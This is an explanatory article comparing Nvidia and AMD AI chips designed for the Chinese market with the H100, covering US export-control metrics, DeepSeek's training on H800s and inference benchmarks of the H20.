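# How AI chips made for China compare with Nvidia's H100

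## How AI chips are measured and how the export rules score them

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Data centres use them by the thousand, first to train a model and then to run it for users. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China, and Nvidia and its rival AMD have designed chips with reduced performance to comply with each version of the limits. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which powered the first wave of large-scale language-model services, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

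A chip made for China can do a small fraction of the H100's arithmetic per second and still match or beat its memory speed. Some AI work depends mostly on arithmetic and some mostly on memory, so the same chip can be several times slower than the H100 at one job and as fast or faster at another. The 2022 and 2023 export rules limited arithmetic, and the 2022 rule also limited the links between chips, but neither restricted memory speed.

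### Four measures of a chip

Computing speed is the figure vendors advertise most. It is measured in TFLOPS (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) and varies with the number format. AI models mostly use 16-bit numbers (BF16) or 8-bit numbers (FP8). A chip that handles both usually runs twice as fast in FP8, but with less precision.

Memory capacity is the amount of data that fits in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked next to the processor. This memory holds the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its working data. Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from this memory per second. Link speed is the rate at which chips in one server exchange data. On Nvidia's chips, it is the speed of NVLink, the company's direct connection between processors.

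| | H100 SXM | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 speed | 989 TFLOPS | 2,250 TFLOPS |
| Dense FP8 speed | 1,979 TFLOPS | 4,500 TFLOPS |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

SXM is the version of the H100 for servers with four or eight linked chips. Nvidia also sells a plug-in version, the H100 NVL, with 94 GB of memory but slower arithmetic and links. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation. The B200 speeds in the table are derived from Nvidia's totals for a board of eight chips, and the memory figures from its totals for a complete eight-chip server.

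Nvidia's headline speeds are easy to misread because they often assume sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips the corresponding multiplications. The sparse figure is double the dense one, which is the speed without sparsity. A datasheet footnote reads "Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity" (NVIDIA, 2024). Nvidia's H100 product page lists sparse speeds of 1,979 TFLOPS for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, so 1,979 is both the chip's sparse BF16 speed and its dense FP8 speed. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure introduces an error of a factor of two.

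Link speeds are also easy to misread. NVLink moves data both ways at once, and Nvidia's figure of 900 GB/s for the H100 adds the two directions together. SemiAnalysis counts one direction, so it lists the H100 at 450 GB/s and, in *NVIDIA B200*, the B200 at 900 GB/s. Comparing Nvidia's H100 figure with SemiAnalysis' B200 figure would make the two chips' links look equally fast, when the B200's are twice as fast. Using the one-way figure could also make the H100 appear to fall below the 2022 export limit of 600 GB/s, which counted both directions.

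### Training, prefill and decode

Training adjusts a model's weights using an enormous body of text. Chips process many passages at once, so they use each weight they fetch from memory in many calculations, and computing speed usually limits how fast training runs. Training a large model also takes many chips, which must keep exchanging results. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, call fast links between chips "a first-order design constraint" because the largest models far exceed the memory of any single device.

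Running a finished model, called inference, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's whole prompt, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The chip can process all the tokens in parallel, loading a block of weights and applying it to every token before moving on to the next block. Unless the prompt is very short, this keeps the arithmetic units busy, so a chip with more TFLOPS finishes sooner.

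Decode is the stage in which the model writes its answer, one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from HBM again. If it is serving a single request, it uses each weight only once per fetch, so fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic and much of the processor sits idle. Memory bandwidth therefore sets the speed, and extra TFLOPS would change little.

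Operators can change this balance by raising the batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together in one step. Each weight the chip fetches then serves every request in the batch, and if the batch is large enough, computing speed again limits much of the work. But each request has its own KV cache, the stored record of its earlier tokens, and the chip must read every cache again at each step. Patel and Singh therefore conclude that the part of decode that uses the cache still depends on memory bandwidth at any batch size.

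The cache also takes up memory. The weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fill 140 GB at 16 bits each. Patel and Singh calculate that one request would add 1.3 GB of cache at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. A single H100 cannot hold even the weights in that format, so an operator has to split the model across chips or store each weight in fewer bits. A chip with more memory can hold more of the model, or more requests at once, which gives it some advantage apart from its speed.

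Engineers describe the trade-off with the roofline model, which compares the number of operations in a task with the number of bytes the chip must fetch to do them. Computing speed limits tasks with many operations per byte, and memory bandwidth limits tasks with few. Prefill is usually limited by computing speed and small-batch decode by memory bandwidth.

### Total processing performance and performance density

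The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies the export rules, reduces a chip's computing speed to a single score. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) named this score total processing performance, or TPP, and defined it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. On datasheets, this counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Multiplying the dense TFLOPS on a datasheet by the bit length therefore gives the score. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

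The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8 and 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16. The two scores are almost the same because the longer format halves the speed and doubles the multiplier. In FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific computing, Nvidia's figure of 67 TFLOPS gives only 4,288. BIS takes the highest result, so the H100's TPP is 15,832. The same calculation for the B200 gives 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. BIS bases these scores on manufacturers' published claims of theoretical peak speed, and they don't measure how fast a chip runs any particular model.

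Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GH100* lists the H100's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits, at 814 square millimetres. The H100's performance density is therefore 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4.

According to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the area includes only logic dies made by a process that uses "a non-planar transistor architecture", which typically means 16 nanometres or below. A BIS official clarified in November 2023 that on-die caches count towards the area but separate stacks of HBM do not. Adding HBM therefore changes neither score. CSET treats density as a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is, because better designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into the same area.

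### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first limits on 7 October 2022, and the entry for AI chips took effect two weeks later. BIS was concerned about China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met tests for both link speed and computing speed. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

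A chip met the link test if its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the total in both directions across all its connections to other chips, was at least 600 GB/s. Traffic to "volatile memories", which include HBM, did not count. A chip met the computing test if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier form of TPP, the bit length times the dense operations per second in trillions. It could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second or with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) presented the combination of tests as narrow, aimed at chips that were very powerful and "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips".

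The H100 met both tests easily. Its score is 3.3 times the limit, and NVLink alone gives it 900 GB/s. But a chip that fell short on either test was not controlled, so a designer could keep all of the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth and slow only the links. The slowdown had to be one that programming could not reverse, since the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster rate. CSET notes that Nvidia designed its first China chips around this link limit.

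### The limits of October 2023

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the combined test. It wrote in the new rule that it had learned that certain chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. On 17 October 2023, BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. In one reply to a commenter in the rule, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", but the new limits contain no interconnect bandwidth test.

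TPP replaced the older score because BIS agreed with commenters that the calculation had been ambiguous. The threshold stayed at 4,800, now without any condition on links, and BIS added limits that combine a lower TPP with performance density. For chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", the result is this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
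| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Any other data-centre chip falls outside these limits. Where the table shows a notice requirement, BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence. CSET describes this procedure as an expedited licence. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are covered only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and they require only notice.

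BIS added density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. For example, four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each have slightly more theoretical computing speed in total than one H100, but a TPP limit of 4,800 alone would let all four through. Under the 2023 rule, each of these chips needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, which means its circuits cover about 676 square millimetres of silicon or less. If they cover more than that, up to 2,500 square millimetres, the chip still requires notice. Mounting the four chips on one circuit board would not avoid the limits either, because BIS adds up the scores of everything on the board.

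CSET gives another reason for the two-part design. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates newer chips from older ones with the same total speed, and the data-centre condition exempts most gaming products. The lower tier also reflects BIS's judgement that these chips were less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor".

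The density limits restrict small dies most. A die of 300 square millimetres needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,776, which gives it a density of 5.92. A die the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres, would reach that density only at a TPP of about 4,819, by which point the limit of 4,800 on TPP alone already applies. A die that large requires a notice once its TPP reaches 2,400. A chip designer could therefore keep the TPP of such a die just under 2,400, about 15% of the H100's, and sell it to China under these limits with neither a licence nor a notice.

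The calculation did not include memory bandwidth, which is how fast the processor can read its memory. Under the 2023 rule, a design with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors is a warning sign that obliges a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to investigate whether the chip is restricted. But BIS did not cap how much HBM an exported chip could have, and it began limiting memory bandwidth only in April 2025. Until then, a chip with 15% of the H100's computing speed could have faster memory than the H100 and NVLink at the full 900 GB/s.

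## October 2022 to early 2024: the A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and MI308

### The A800 and H800

In November 2022, a month after the first limits, Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 for China. The A100 is the generation before the H100. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*, an Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023.

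Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for server buyers, describes NVLink speed as the "only difference" between the A800 and the A100. NVLink runs at 600 GB/s on the A100 and 400 GB/s on the A800. The A800 kept the A100's dense BF16 speed of 312 TFLOPS, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the 2022 limit of 4,800. It escaped the rule only because its links total 464 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s limit. That total includes 64 GB/s for PCIe, the standard connection between a chip and the rest of its server.

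Nvidia cut the H800's links further. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the H800's NVLink speed is 400 GB/s, down from the H100's 900 GB/s. If the H800's PCIe connection matches the H100's, which the server seller Source Code lists at 128 GB/s, NVLink and PCIe together provide 528 GB/s. Nvidia also reduced the H800's FP64 speed, which makes no difference to language models.

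The H800 was as fast as the H100 in the formats that AI models use. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 432 TFLOPS in training, which Zhao and colleagues give as 43.7% of the BF16 peak. That implies a peak of about 988 TFLOPS, effectively the same as the H100's 989. The H800 therefore scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it was still legal to sell to China.

Nvidia also sold the H800 as a plug-in card with slower memory. Luo, Fan and colleagues tested this card in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) and list its memory bandwidth as 2,039 GB/s. Their results are weak evidence about the version in DeepSeek's servers.

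US officials had expected the 2022 rule to do much more, according to *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based his account on conversations with current and former officials. The officials knew that the rule would block the A100 and H100, and inferred that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that met only one of the rule's two tests, as it would for any new AI chip.

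Nvidia didn't need a new design to make the A800. It builds redundancy into its chips and can modify them after manufacture, so that small defects don't ruin them. According to Allen, it used this mechanism to blow fuses on A100s, which slowed the links between chips but left their processing power unchanged.

Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed sales to China of more than $9 billion for the year ending that month. There are no precise figures for A800 and H800 shipments, but SemiAnalysis estimated them in the hundreds of thousands, according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules*.

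### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-known test of the H800 is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of the chips and released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so slow links are a particular problem because tokens must travel between chips and back in many layers.

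DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits each large multiplication across several chips, which must combine their partial results before the model can continue. It works well over fast NVLink, but Zhao and colleagues found it inefficient at the H800's reduced NVLink speed. The engineers instead placed different layers and experts on different chips, which still have to communicate but do not share the work of every multiplication.

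The engineers also limited how many servers each token could be sent to. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to eight of 256 others. The engineers divided the 256 into eight groups and put each group on its own eight-chip server. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, a chip would have to send it over the network eight times. V3 chooses experts on at most four servers, so a chip sends the token at most four times. Once the token reaches a server, NVLink carries it to the other chips there. This is faster than using the network, since even the H800's NVLink moves 200 GB/s in each direction, while a network card moves 50 GB/s.

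Each server had eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, one per chip. Zhao and colleagues say that these compensated for the slower NVLink. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips process one batch of tokens while another is travelling between them, so they spend less time waiting.

These measures used up some of the H800's computing power. During training, up to 20 of each chip's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, handled communication instead. Zhao and colleagues report no equivalent run on H100s, so it is hard to say how much time the slower links added to training. The limit of four servers per token was not a direct response to the export rule, because it mainly saves traffic on the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed. It would also be useful on H100s.

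The training took about 2.79 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the final, successful run, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. Heise's *DeepSeek* quotes the developers' caveat that it leaves out "previous research and ablation experiments", meaning the smaller runs in which they tested their ideas. The figure is also an estimate of rental cost, not the price of a data centre.

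The chip-hour count is consistent with DeepSeek's other figures. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training run would take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek greatly understated the chip-hours for the final run, though it is not independent confirmation, because the figures all come from DeepSeek.

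### The dispute over what V3 shows

Many commentators concluded from V3 that the export controls had failed, which seems right about the 2022 limit on link speed. DeepSeek's chips had less than half of the H100's NVLink speed, yet it trained a model that competed with leading American ones. It needed skilled engineers to work around the slow links, but not different chips. Allen judges the models that DeepSeek had released by January 2025 to be comparable to the best American models of summer 2024.

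V3 provides much less evidence about the effect of limits on computing speed, because the H800 matched the H100's computing speed and DeepSeek could buy the chip legally until October 2023. Allen sees "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed, but rejects the further conclusion that AI developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips. Zhao and colleagues also report that the controls limited the size of their network, which was designed to connect up to 16,384 chips. They deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

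Some people doubt that DeepSeek used only H800s. H100s were illegal to export to China, so the company would have had a reason to hide any it had. Allen cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Hopper chips, at least 10,000 of them H100s. Chinese media also claimed that DeepSeek trained R1, a later model, on H100s.

But Allen repeats the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of V3's design choices make most sense for chips with slow links. DeepSeek would have had little reason to make those choices if it had planned to train V3 on H100s. Allen concludes that a developer can train a model like V3 on H800s alone, but that this does not prove DeepSeek owned no other chips. The first conclusion matters more for judging the link limit.

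### The H20, L20 and L2

The October 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Both chips already scored above 4,800, and once BIS dropped the link test, that score alone was enough to require a licence. Officials said the new density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, but the rule would have covered both chips without it. By 26 October, Lenovo had withdrawn its A800 products.

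On 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) revealed three replacement chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and reported that Nvidia already had samples. It described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on computing speed and density. The H20 reached customers in small batches in early 2024. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware reported detailed specifications for all three chips from a retailer's website in *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*. The table compares them with the H100 and the MI308, AMD's chip for China.

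| Chip | Dense FP8 TFLOPS | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 GB HBM | 4.0 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 48 GB GDDR6 | 0.86 TB/s | PCIe only, 64 GB/s |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | No limit at this TPP | 24 GB GDDR6 | 0.3 TB/s | PCIe only, 64 GB/s |
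| MI308 | Unknown, under 600 | Under 4,800 | Unknown | 192 GB HBM | About 5.3 TB/s | Unknown |

The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1% below the threshold of 2,400. It uses the same large die as the H100, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. That is below the limit of 3.2 for chips with its TPP, so the H20 needed neither a licence nor a notice under the 2023 rule.

Unlike the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, the H20 has the H100's full NVLink speed but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. Nvidia could keep the full link speed because the export rules no longer tested it. The H20 has 20% more memory capacity than the H100 and 19% more memory bandwidth. It uses 400 watts, compared with up to 700 for the H100.

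The H20's slower arithmetic is a severe handicap for training. To match the total BF16 speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a company would need about 13,700 H20s. Tom's Hardware gives prices of about $200,000 for a server with eight H20s and $280,000 for one with eight H800s. At those prices, the H20 servers would cost about $342 million and the H800 servers about $72 million. This comparison assumes that the larger cluster would run just as efficiently, which is optimistic because its chips would have to exchange data across many more servers. After the 2023 rule, a company could still train a model like V3 on legal chips, but the hardware would cost nearly five times as much.

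The L20 and L2 are smaller plug-in cards. They belong to Ada Lovelace, a separate Nvidia generation for graphics and lighter AI work, though some early reports, including Wccftech's *NVIDIA preps more Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese market* (2023), wrongly described them as Hopper chips like the H20. They use GDDR6, the kind of memory found in graphics cards, which is much slower than HBM, and neither has NVLink.

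The L20 scores 239 × 8 = 1,912, so its density must be below 3.2. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* (2023) reports a density of 3.1, citing SemiAnalysis. The L2 scores 193 × 8 = 1,544, which is below 1,600, so no density limit applies to it.

Nvidia cut the L20 and L2 less than the H20 because their ordinary versions were already much slower than the H100. The L20 is most similar to the L40, which Lenovo Press lists at 362 dense FP8 TFLOPS. The L20 has about two thirds of that speed and the same 48 GB of memory. It is even further behind the L40S, a faster version of the L40 that also has 48 GB. The L2 is similar to the L4 and has the same memory capacity and bandwidth. Source Code lists the L4 at 485 TFLOPS with sparsity, or about 242 without it, so the L2 is about 20% slower.

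The L20 and L2 can both run small and medium-sized language models. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up about 35 GB, so it fits on one L20 and leaves up to 13 GB for KV caches, enough for about ten requests of 4,000 tokens each. For a single request, the L20's memory bandwidth limits decoding to 25 tokens per second, compared with about 96 on an H100. The L2 can hold an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, which takes up 16 GB, and generate at most 19 tokens per second.

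The L20 and L2 are a poor fit for larger models, which an operator would have to split across several cards. The cards would exchange data over PCIe at 64 GB/s, about a fourteenth of the H100's NVLink speed. Long prompts would also be slow to process, since the L20 has only 12% of the H100's computing speed and the L2 has 10%.

### AMD's MI308

AMD faced the same limits. Its leading AI chip at the end of 2023 was the MI300X, which AMD rates at 2,615 dense FP8 TFLOPS, about a third more than the H100. That gives the MI300X a TPP of roughly 20,900. Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD lists mystery MI388X AI GPU in official docs* that AMD had told investors the October 2023 rule applied to the MI300X and several of its other chips. The MI308 is a reduced version of the MI300X for China.

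AMD does not appear to have published the MI308's computing speed, and third-party figures are unreliable. For example, the FPSBench hardware database entry *AMD Radeon Instinct MI308X* lists 19,456 processing units at 2,100 MHz. These figures match the MI300X's, and a chip with that much computing power would have needed an export licence.

To sell the MI308 without a licence under the rule, AMD had to keep its TPP below 4,800, and therefore its speed below 600 dense FP8 TFLOPS. That is at most 23% of the MI300X's speed and 30% of the H100's. The density limits may have forced AMD to go lower still.

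The MI308 seems to keep the MI300X's memory unchanged. FPSBench lists 192 GB of HBM, the capacity that ASBIS's *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions* gives for the MI300X, and a memory connection as wide as the MI300X's. If the memory also runs at the same speed, its bandwidth is 5.3 TB/s. The MI308 would then have 2.4 times the H100's memory capacity and 1.6 times its bandwidth, a larger advantage in both than the H20's.

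## November 2023 to 2026: does the H20 run language models faster than the H100?

Published figures for the H20's performance range from about 15% of the H100's to more than 120%. In November 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that the H20 was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference". The public part of their article doesn't give the model, batch size or prompt length, or indicate whether the figure was measured or calculated. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, repeats the 20% figure without conditions and cites only that article for it. In *Ban the H20*, Somala writes that the H20 has 20% higher peak tokens per second and 25% less delay between tokens than the H100 "at low batch sizes".

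The lowest figure compares only computing speed, as *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) does. It is a good guide to training and prefill speed but a poor guide to decode speed.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives a third figure, crediting the H20 with "only three-quarters of the performance" of the H100. Its source is Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, which reports scores from Geekbench 6, a general benchmark. The H20 scored 248,992, which is 71% of the full-speed H100's 352,212 and 88% of the score for a slower H100 version. Geekbench does not run a language model, so this figure is of little use for either stage of inference. It is also misleading for training, which Gupta and colleagues were discussing.

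### What the specifications predict

The 20% claim can be checked with a short calculation. Take a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights in FP8. The weights fill 70 GB, so they fit on either chip. In each decode step the chip reads all 70 GB once and performs about two operations per weight for every request in the batch. If reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, the step takes as long as the slower of the two:

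step time = the longer of 70 GB / memory bandwidth and 2 × 70 billion × batch size / computing speed

Reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100. The arithmetic for one request takes only 0.47 milliseconds on the H20 and 0.07 on the H100. These times exclude the KV caches.

| Batch size | H20 step | H100 step | H20 total tokens/s | H100 total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
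| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 128 | 60.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 6,130 |
| 295 | 139.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 14,120 |

At small batches the H20 is 19% faster than the H100, matching its 19% higher memory bandwidth. That makes the 2023 claim plausible for a chip serving a few requests at a time. The higher bandwidth would cut the delay by only 16%, which is not enough to explain the 25% reduction that Somala gives.

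At a batch of 37 requests, the H20 starts to spend longer on arithmetic than on reading from memory, and adding requests no longer raises its total output. The H100 overtakes it at a batch of about 44 and keeps gaining until about 295, where it is 6.7 times faster, the full ratio of the two chips' computing speeds.

In the roofline model, memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed until the work requires more operations per byte than the chip's computing speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Above that threshold, computing speed is the limit. Liu puts the threshold at 74 operations per byte for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. An FP8 weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per request, so in this example the thresholds correspond to batches of 37 and 295 requests.

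Prefill is far above both points. A 4,096-token prompt needs about 573 trillion operations, which take at least 1.9 seconds on the H20 and 0.3 seconds on the H100. Liu finds a similar gap for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 spread over 16 chips. If the chips run at half their peak speed, an 8,192-token prompt takes at least 256 milliseconds on H20s and about 38 milliseconds on H100s.

### KV caches and mixture-of-experts models

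Including the KV caches in the comparison favors the H20, first because it has more room for them. After loading the 70 GB of weights, it has about 26 GB free, against 10 GB on the H100. Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 GB of cache per request at about 4,000 tokens, so the H20 can hold 20 requests and the H100 seven. A single H100 therefore never reaches the batch of 44 at which it would catch up. With their memories full, both chips take about 24 milliseconds per step, and the H20 produces about 2.8 times as many tokens.

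This advantage shrinks when an operator splits the model across a server. Eight H20s have 698 GB free after storing one copy of the weights, and eight H100s have 570 GB, so both can run large batches. But the H20 still reads the caches faster. With 295 requests of 4,000 tokens each, a step would take about 30 milliseconds on the H20 server and 17 on the H100 server, so the H100's lead falls from 6.7 times to 1.7. This estimate assumes the chips process the weights and the caches in turn, and it ignores the time they spend exchanging data.

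DeepSeek's models read the cache with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the cache heavily but does much more arithmetic on each byte. *AMLA* (2025) lists about 242 operations per byte for MLA with 128 heads, as in DeepSeek's models, and eight for the grouped-query attention in Llama 3. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H20 is limited by computing speed above 37 operations per byte, and the H100 above about 295. Reading an MLA cache is therefore limited by computing speed on the H20 but by memory bandwidth on the H100.

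*GQLA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory. Attention tuned for the H800 is limited by compute on the H20-3e and leaves some of the chip's memory bandwidth unused.

Mixture-of-experts models, however, remain limited by memory reads up to much larger batches. A large batch makes the chips read nearly all the experts, but each token still uses only a few of them in its arithmetic. For a DeepSeek-V3.2-style model on 16 H20s, Liu calculates that arithmetic on the weights starts to take longer than reading them at about 670 requests across the cluster, about 18 times the figure for a dense model. Including the attention arithmetic at a context of 8,192 tokens lowers the threshold to roughly 225 requests.

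Whether the H20s reach that limit depends on how the operator arranges the model. In the production setup that Liu analyses, every chip stores the full cache, so memory runs out at about 70 requests, before arithmetic becomes the main limit. Giving each chip the caches of different requests raises the capacity to about 644 requests, enough for arithmetic to become the main limit.

### DeepSeek's models on H20, H100 and H800 servers

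The best H20 measurements come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, on 96 GB H20s using SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. With 4,096-token prompts, each eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens per second in prefill or produced 5,700 output tokens per second in decode.

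The most comparable H100 test is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which ran DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s with an earlier version of SGLang. With 2,000-token prompts, each server reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second, 3.2 and 3.9 times the H20 results. Some of that difference comes from the shorter prompts. LMSYS also published results for prompts of about 4,000 tokens, which allow a closer comparison. The table adds DeepSeek's own H800 results, which are the per-chip figures from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) multiplied by eight.

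| Tokens per second per eight chips, prompts of about 4,000 tokens | H20 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, input tokens | 16,500 | 50,302 | 62,700 |
| Decode, output tokens | 5,700 | 17,373 | 18,600 |

At this prompt length the H100 is about three times as fast in both stages. The decode comparison is imperfect, partly because LMSYS spread decode over 72 chips and Ant Group over 16. A larger group leaves each chip more memory for caches, which allows larger batches. The H100 figure is also partly simulated. Both tests used multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses extra tokens and then checks them, but LMSYS simulated its overhead and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right.

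The H800 result can be compared with the H20's at about the same speed for the user. DeepSeek's H800s produced 2,325 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token, with 128 requests on each chip. Ant Group limited its H20s to 32 requests per chip to stay under 50 milliseconds, and got 675 tokens per second per chip. The H800 has the H100's computing speed and almost the same memory bandwidth, and it produced 3.4 times as many tokens per second as the H20, although it ran DeepSeek's own software.

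Ant Group's other results suggest that the H20's arithmetic speed was limiting its output. Increasing the number of requests per chip by 50%, from 32 to 48, raised output by only 6%, to 714 tokens per second. Guessing more tokens ahead, which requires extra arithmetic, raised output by 21% at a batch size of one but cut it by 18% at a batch size of 32. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chip becomes compute-bound at large batch sizes.

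The H20 did better in prefill than its specifications suggest, reaching a third of the H100's throughput with 15% of the H100's computing speed. Assuming two operations for each of the 37 billion weights that a token uses, the H20s ran at about 52% of their FP8 peak and the H100s at about 24%. Slower chips are easier to keep busy because computation takes longer on them, so delays from communication and uneven loads take up a smaller share of the total time.

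No one appears to have published a test of the two chips with the same model, software version and number of chips, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the H100 is still the faster chip for this kind of service, because its lead of about three times is too large to come only from the differences in setup.

### One request at a time

The H20 should do best when it serves one request at a time. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reported 271 tokens per second for a single request with a prompt of about 262,000 tokens. The test ran the 1.6-trillion-weight model on one server with eight 141 GB H20s. Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, reached 383.7 tokens per second. That is only 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and about 46 times its peak computing speed. The peak speed comparison counts the B300's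 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 lacks.

The B300 figure comes from a separate source, so this was not a controlled test either. Much of the H20's speed came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The chip can then produce several tokens each time it reads the large model's weights from memory, and the checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. In a related setup with two servers and 8,000-token prompts, speculative decoding raised the speed from 38 tokens per second to 172.

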